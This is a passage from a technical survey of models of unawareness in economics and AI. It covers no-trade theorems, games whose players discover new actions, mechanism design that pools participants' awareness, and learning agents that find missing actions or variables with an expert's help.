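The buyer is certain that the seller expects 90, when the seller in fact expects 80. Heifetz and colleagues deny that the buyer is deluded, because no agent in the lattice ever believes the negation of a true event. That guarantee is correct, but it does not cover this belief, because "the seller expects 90" is true at some states and false at their extensions, and so is not an event in the model. The buyer and the seller can therefore hold false beliefs about amounts of money even though neither believes the negation of a true event.

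Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, allow false beliefs about the facts as well. They recast the sale as a game in which Nature decides whether there will be an innovation or a lawsuit, the buyer may offer a fixed price, and the seller may accept. Each player sees the game tree with some branches missing. The buyer's tree has no branch for the lawsuit, so she believes that Nature took the branch without a lawsuit, even if this is false. Grant and Quiggin delete branches for a practical reason. If one instead merged two branches with different payoffs, as a poorer vocabulary would require, it would be unclear what payoff the merged branch should have. The same problem arises in the lattice when one must choose between 120 and 110.

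A buyer who had thought of the lawsuit and given it probability zero would also expect the firm to be worth 100, but she would be certain that there would be no lawsuit. The unaware buyer assigns no probability to a lawsuit or to its absence, because someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of its negation.

Suppose that the seller gives the lawsuit positive probability and the innovation probability zero, and the buyer does the reverse. They could discuss their differences openly, each thinking the other mistaken, and be commonly certain that both strictly prefer to trade. A small transaction fee would not stop them. This does not contradict the theorem, because they could not have a positive common prior. The unaware buyer and seller could not have this conversation without changing their minds, because the first mention of a lawsuit would make the buyer aware of it.

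### An offer above 90

Suppose the buyer fears a rival bidder and offers 95. The seller is certain that she expects the firm to be worth 90, so a rational buyer would not pay that much in any state he considers possible. He could conclude that she is irrational, or that she has thought of something he has not. The no-trade theorem does not determine which he should conclude, because it describes beliefs at a single moment, not how people revise them when something they thought impossible happens.

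In Grant and Quiggin's model, the seller cannot deduce the second conclusion. They prove that a player never believes there is a proposition she is unaware of, because she evaluates "there is a proposition" within the game as she sees it, and she is aware of everything in that game.

*Knowing that you do not know everything* (Rathke 2026) derives a related result in a single state space from only two assumptions, monotonicity and truth (what an agent knows is true). Truth gives K¬K(Ω) ⊆ ¬K(Ω). Since ¬K(Ω) ⊆ Ω, monotonicity gives K¬K(Ω) ⊆ K(Ω). K(Ω) and ¬K(Ω) are disjoint, so K¬K(Ω) = ∅. An agent who does not know Ω therefore never knows that she does not know it.

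Rathke's conclusion that an agent cannot know whether she knows everything is too strong. If K(Ω) = Ω, then KK(Ω) = Ω, so an agent who always knows Ω also knows that she knows it. Moreover, knowing Ω means knowing only the tautologies. An agent who knows that she does not know whether it will rain knows that she does not know everything. The result is more convincing as a claim about unawareness, since under the 1998 axioms an agent who is unaware of something does not know Ω.

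Rathke adds that learning does not remove the limit, because an agent who discovers a new event learns that she had been missing something, but not whether she still is. Grant and Quiggin draw a stronger lesson from the same experience because they allow induction. Someone who has often been surprised has reason to expect more surprises. She can also generalise from what other people overlook. The buyer sees that the seller has overlooked the innovation, and may infer that she too has overlooked something. That inference is correct here, though it rests on a sample of one. An offer of 95 gives the seller better evidence than either kind of induction, because it concerns this particular firm.

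Grant and Quiggin propose that people should rule out an action when induction suggests that it will have unforeseen consequences. With this rule, they obtain a no-trade result for the firm. *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012) interprets the precautionary principle in environmental policy as a similar rule of thumb for people who may face unfavourable surprises. Grant and Quiggin acknowledge that extreme caution could be paralysing, and say that experience can also teach people which decisions are simple enough to trust. In the sale at 90, caution costs nothing on average, because a fully aware observer would also value the firm at 90. If the buyer could run the firm better than the seller, the same caution might prevent a useful sale.

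Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung model unawareness of objects, such as the mould Penicillium rubens, instead of unawareness of events, such as the mould having antibiotic properties. Meier and Schipper report that Board and Chung prove a no-trade theorem for finite spaces in two opposite cases. In the first, "living in denial", all the agents are certain that there is nothing they are unaware of. In the second, "living under paranoia", all are certain that there is something. Neither case describes the seller, who felt sure that he had missed nothing until the offer of 95 made him doubt it.

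Schipper (2022), in *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness*, extends the lattice to represent this kind of doubt. He gives each state a domain of discourse, a set of events that may include some the state's own vocabulary cannot express. He compares this to a German who hears an Inuit say that "muruaneq" fell today. The German does not know that the word means soft, deep snow, but he realises that it refers to something.

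The simplest example has a single fact, q. The poorer space has two states with empty descriptions, which differ only in whether their domain of discourse includes events about q. An agent who cannot tell these states apart considers it possible that she is unaware of something, and also possible that she is not. This differs from Grant and Quiggin's result because "there is something" can now range over events outside her vocabulary.

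In another example, the agent can tell the two states apart. At one of them, she knows that an expert might be aware of something she is not. KU introspection still holds, because she never knows that she is unaware of q in particular.

A third example could describe a broker in the sale of the firm. One person is unaware of both p and q, the second is aware only of p, and the third only of q. The first can know that each of the others might be aware of something she is unaware of, and that they are not both aware of the same such thing. So a broker who had never heard of the innovation or the lawsuit could know that the buyer and the seller were overlooking different things.

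Schipper's model can represent the seller's suspicion that the buyer has thought of something the seller has not. But it does not include probabilities, which Schipper leaves to future work, so it does not determine how likely the seller should think this is or how much more than 95 he should ask for.

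## Games and learning agents whose model of the world grows

The seller's reaction to an offer of 95 depends on what he thinks of next, so a theory of that reaction must let people act, observe each other and discover things they had not conceived of. *Dynamic unawareness and rationalizable behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2013) extends the lattice to games that people play in stages.

### Trees instead of state spaces

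Game theorists draw such a game as a tree. Each node is a point where someone moves or the game ends, each branch is an action, and each ending gives every player a payoff. A player's information set at a node contains the nodes she considers possible when play reaches it.

In the 2013 model, a family of trees replaces the state spaces. The richest tree contains every action anyone can take, and removing actions from it gives the poorer ones. A player at a node of the richest tree may have an information set in a poorer tree, in which case she takes the poorer tree to be the game. Most of the conditions on information sets adapt those on the possibility correspondence. Others concern how a player's view holds up over time. She remembers her own moves, and she expects the set of actions she can conceive of to stay the same.

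A poorer tree lacks branches instead of merging them, as in Grant and Quiggin's version of the sale. Its endings have the same payoffs as in the richest tree, and a player whose tree lacks an action in effect expects nobody to take it.

A strategy gives an action for each of a player's information sets, in every tree of the family. It cannot be a plan she makes before the first move, as it can in a standard game, because she cannot plan to use an action she has not conceived of. Instead, it lists what she would do in each state of mind she might come to have. If her information set lies in a poorer tree, the action she chooses there is also her move in the richest tree. Other players have beliefs only about the parts of her strategy they can conceive of.

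To predict behaviour, Heifetz and colleagues adapt extensive-form rationalizability, which David Pearce introduced in 1984. It works by elimination:

- Discard every strategy that is not optimal under any beliefs about the other players. The beliefs must fit what the player has seen at each information set, and she must update them by conditioning whenever she can.
- Restrict the beliefs. If surviving strategies of the other players could have led to an information set, she must be certain there that they are using surviving strategies. Discard whatever is no longer optimal.
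- Repeat until no more strategies drop out.

A player who reasons this way explains a surprising move as rational whenever possible, which game theorists call forward induction. But the seller can explain the offer of 95 only with strategies he can conceive of. If his tree has no innovation in it and the offer does not make him think of one, he must conclude that the buyer is irrational. The description of the game has to specify whether an offer makes a player think of something new, because the theory does not derive this.

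### An equilibrium that lasts one round

The opening example in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper 2021) has two players, who could be a manager and an employee. The manager can do a job herself or delegate it. If she delegates, the employee can take one of three actions, but the manager has thought of only two of them. Her information set at the start therefore lies in a tree without the third action. The employee is aware of all three and knows that the manager has overlooked one.

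As the manager sees it, delegating gives her a higher payoff than doing the job herself whatever the employee does, so she delegates. The employee then takes the third action, which is his best choice in every case. He receives 10 and she receives 0. Since she has now seen the third action, her information set at this ending lies in the richer tree.

The next time they meet, the trees and payoffs are the same, but the game is different because the manager's information set at the start is now in the richer tree. She expects the third action, so she does the job herself, which gives her a payoff above 0. There is nothing left to discover, and they can keep playing this second game the same way forever.

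Every solution economists had proposed for games with unawareness predicts delegation and then the third action in the first game. Schipper agrees that rational players would do this once, but he denies that it is an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each player does what is best given what the others do, and players are usually expected to know what the others do because they have learned it by playing the same game before. Here, one round is enough to change the manager's mind. Equilibrium therefore cannot be expected to predict lasting behaviour until discovery has stopped. Rationalizability already predicts the first round without assuming that anyone's beliefs are correct.

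Schipper instead adapts self-confirming equilibrium, which must meet three conditions along the path that the players actually follow:

- Each player's awareness is the same from beginning to end.
- Each player's actions are optimal given her beliefs.
- Those beliefs agree with everything she observes, and she never has to revise them.

Players may still be wrong about what would happen if someone deviated from the path of play. The first game has no self-confirming equilibrium, because rational play always changes the manager's awareness.

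### How discovery comes to an end

Schipper calls the rewritten game the discovered version of the original. In it, a player's information sets move up from the poorer trees to the least tree that covers everything she became aware of during play, and she keeps what she knew about earlier moves. A discovery process starts from one game and moves each round to the discovered version that the players' strategies produce.

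Each discovery in such a process adds awareness, so the process can never return to a game it has left. Because only finitely many games have the same richest tree, the process must stop. It ends in a game where play reveals nothing new, which Schipper calls a self-confirming game.

His main theorem is that, for every finite game with unawareness, some discovery process in which players use only rationalizable strategies leads to a self-confirming game that has a self-confirming equilibrium, also in rationalizable strategies. Players may need to randomise, as they do in standard games such as matching pennies. The theorem requires players to know their own payoffs when a round ends and to care only about the current round. The first requirement excludes cases like that of Röntgen, who discovered X-rays without realising that they were harmful.

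The theorem does not guarantee that everyone ends up fully aware. In a second example, the manager has an extra action that she can use only if the employee first makes a particular choice. The employee has never thought of this action, and without it that choice looks worse to him than his favourite, so he never makes it and never discovers the action. Both would do better if he made that choice, but she has no way to tell him within the game. If he once made it by mistake, he would discover her action and keep making that choice, and she would never discover his original favourite. An early mistake can therefore affect what people end up aware of.

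Players can also reveal actions on purpose. In another of Schipper's examples, player 1 can stay out and receive a payoff of 2, or enter a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. If player 2 knew that she had given up 2 to enter, he would infer that she was aiming for her preferred outcome and go along with it. But he is unaware that she could have stayed out, so he can't make this inference. If they play twice, she stays out the first time to show him the option and enters the second time.

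The condition that players care only about the current round matters most for someone who suspects that he has overlooked something. Suppose a player can end a game and receive 4, or continue in a way that seems to guarantee only 3 but would reveal an action he has not conceived of. A player without suspicions takes the 4. Schipper sketches an extension in which the player's tree has branches labelled "something" and "another thing". If these branches have high enough payoffs, continuing is the only rationalizable choice. But the modeller has to supply those payoffs, because nothing the player can conceive of determines them.

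### An auction that pools awareness

The manager and the employee could have gained from an institution that revealed hidden actions. Pram and Schipper (2025) design such an institution in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*. Critics say procurement auctions stifle the exchange of expertise that complex projects need, and US government agencies have proposed prohibiting reverse auctions, in which sellers bid the price down, for complex construction.

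Suppose a project has three cost items, a, b and c. Firm 1 has overlooked c and bids 23 for a and 41 for b, a total of 64. Firm 2 has overlooked a and bids 38 for b and 29 for c, a total of 67. The totals cover different work, so choosing the lower one would be a mistake.

In Pram and Schipper's mechanism, a mediator collects the reports and announces every item that anyone has mentioned. Each firm must then elaborate on its report by adding the missing costs without changing the figures it has already given. Firm 1 adds 16 for c, which brings its total to 80. If firm 2 adds 10 for a, its total is 77, so it is the cheaper firm. Anyone may bring up further items in later rounds, and the process stops when no report changes.

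Following the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves principle, each participant's payment reflects their effect on everyone else. Pram and Schipper prove that truthful reporting is then optimal for each participant at every stage, whatever the others do, given the possibilities that participant can conceive of at that stage. The outcome is the most efficient one that the participants can identify with their combined awareness. The buyer can promise an efficient outcome without knowing the items in advance or being able to list the outcomes. For procurement, Pram and Schipper propose a version of the second-price auction that also stays within the buyer's budget and leaves firms free not to take part.

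An item that neither firm has thought of remains hidden. The proof also assumes that each participant's costs or benefits depend only on that participant's own information, so it does not cover the sale of the firm in the previous section, where the lawsuit the seller has in mind would lower the firm's value to the buyer.

### Learning agents with missing actions

Robots can lack actions in a similar sense. A humanoid robot may have more than 20 joints and other degrees of freedom, and its designers can program only a few of the useful sequences of movements. In *MDPs with Unawareness* (2014, first appeared in 2010), Halpern, Rong and Saxena study when an agent can discover the rest.

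They start from a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. In each state the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both the current state and the action. They then remove some actions from the agent's list and add an action called "explore", which may reveal a missing one. The agent therefore suspects from the start that it has overlooked something.

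Let D(j, t) be the probability that the t-th attempt to explore succeeds, given that j actions are missing and all earlier attempts in that state have failed. If one action is missing, the probability that T attempts all fail is the product of 1 − D(1, t) for t from 1 to T. If D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², this product is (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)), which never falls below 1/2, so an agent that explores forever has at most an even chance of finding the action. If instead D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1), the product is 1/(T + 1), and 99 attempts reduce the probability of failure to 1%.

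The two cases differ in whether the sum of D(1, t) over all t is infinite. Halpern and colleagues prove that if the sum is infinite, an agent can get arbitrarily close to the best possible average reward with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee this, even for an agent that knows how many actions it is missing. When the sum is infinite, its growth rate determines how long the agent needs. If the sum up to T grows like the logarithm of T, the agent needs polynomial time, and if it grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm of T, the agent needs exponential time.

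The URMAX algorithm also determines when to stop exploring a state. With at most N states and an acceptable probability of failure δ, the agent explores each state until the sum of D(1, t) reaches ln(4N/δ). For 10 states, a δ of 5% and a constant 1% chance of success per attempt, that takes 669 attempts in each state. The algorithm's weakness is that it needs D as an input. Someone searching a phone for its power button can reasonably estimate D because the surface is finite, but a mathematician looking for a proof technique has no comparable way to know how likely the next hour is to produce one.

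In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019), Innes and Lascarides replace blind exploration with advice from an expert who knows the whole problem. Their agent may be unaware of variables as well as actions, so it can fail to distinguish states that require different behaviour. The expert watches and, only if the agent has done badly for some time, tells it that a different action would have been better in the last step, without fully describing the state.

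The expert's brevity causes misunderstandings that help the agent learn. Suppose a robot has no variable for rain. The expert says on one occasion that fetching an umbrella would have been better than setting off, and on another that setting off would have been better. The two situations look identical to the robot, so the advice seems contradictory. The robot infers that it is missing a variable, asks which one differed, and learns about rain. Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's long-run loss falls below the level the expert tolerates, if every variable matters to the best policy.

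They tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a robot fetches coffee. This task has 6 variables, 4 actions and 256 combinations of state and action, but the robot starts with only one action, moving, and one variable, whether its owner has coffee. The second is a factory task with 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations. In both, the agent converged on optimal behaviour faster than an agent that discarded what it had learned whenever it made a discovery. With a more tolerant expert, the coffee robot typically never learned that it could pick up an umbrella, because it performed well enough without one to avoid correction.

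*Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) applies the same approach to one-step decisions, such as prescribing a drug whose side effects depend on a gene the doctor has never heard of.

These papers prove a theorem about an idealised agent and show that simulated agents succeed with an infallible teacher. None of the learning systems implements the lattice. The coffee robot comes closest. It observes the true state only through the variables it knows, much as a projection would show it, but it does not represent what anyone else is aware of. Its variables are explicitly listed, so what it is unaware of is well defined. Innes and Lascarides point out that the hidden layers of a neural network do not correspond to concepts with explicit meanings. Calling such a network unaware of something is therefore only an analogy until someone specifies what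 counts as its vocabulary.

### What the old beliefs leave open

An agent that discovers a variable must also decide how likely its values are. Suppose that a buyer gives high sales a probability of 1/2 and then conceives of the innovation. As before, the firm is worth 100 with high sales and 80 with low sales, and the innovation adds 20. In the lattice, her old beliefs must be the marginal of her new ones, so high sales must still have a probability of 1/2. All of the following beliefs meet that condition:

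| Her view of the innovation | High sales, innovation | High sales, no innovation | Low sales, innovation | Low sales, no innovation | Expected value of the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 92 |
| As likely as not | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100 |
| It happens exactly when sales are high | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Certain | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 110 |

Her old beliefs thus allow any value from 90 to 110. An analyst who specifies a common prior on the richest space has already chosen a row, but the buyer cannot infer which one from her earlier beliefs.

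Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a principle for such cases in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism. When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, the old ones keep their relative likelihoods, just as the remaining possibilities do when ordinary Bayesian updating eliminates some. High and low sales must therefore stay equally likely. This is true in every row of the table, so the principle rules out none of them.

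The same gap appears when a discovery adds a new possibility instead of dividing old ones. Suppose the manager thought the employee's two familiar actions were equally likely. If she now assigns the third action probability x, reverse Bayesianism assigns (1 − x)/2 to each of the others but does not determine x. In that game she can work out that x = 1, because the third action is always best for the employee. She could not work out x this way for an innovation or a lawsuit that depends on chance.

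A program that discovers a new variable has to assign specific probabilities to hypotheses about it. The agent of Innes and Lascarides gives a share ρ of its belief to hypotheses in which the new variable has an influence, and divides the rest among the old hypotheses in their old proportions. Innes and Lascarides set ρ to 0.1 by hand in their experiments. If the agent had given two hypotheses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, they would fall to 0.54 and 0.36, and their counterparts with the new variable would get 0.06 and 0.04. Until it has data, the agent also treats all values of the new variable as equally likely, which for the buyer would mean an innovation with probability 1/2. These defaults do little harm to an agent that can correct them over thousands of steps of practice, but a buyer who purchases one firm has no such chance.

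### Surprises that no current belief can explain

In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study people who are wrong about what causes what. They begin with a story in which a governor in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras. Local people bred cobras to collect it, some snakes escaped, and the number of cobras rose.

The governor's beliefs are a probability distribution over causal models, which are sets of equations that describe how each variable depends on the others. If every model to which he gives positive probability implies that a bounty reduces the number of snakes, the increase has probability zero, and updating on it by Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore give him a conditional probability system, which specifies in advance what he would believe after any observation, including those he considers impossible.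 They suggest one could interpret the governor as unaware that people might breed snakes.

This fills the gap by assumption. The system covers a fixed, finite set of causal models, and the analyst specifies what the governor will believe after an impossible observation. The governor need not anticipate those beliefs. The system can represent a person who turns to a new explanation, but it does not determine which explanation they should turn to.

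The paper also defines a steady state, in which a person's best action produces only observations that her beliefs can explain. This resembles self-confirming equilibrium, and people can remain seriously mistaken in it. For example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before every dawn, believing that the sun would not rise without it, and the sun rises every day. Halpern and colleagues show that someone who keeps revising her causal beliefs may never settle on stable behaviour, even after infinitely many observations. Schipper's discovery processes, by contrast, always end. His players only add to their awareness, while a person who replaces one causal explanation with another can later return to the first.
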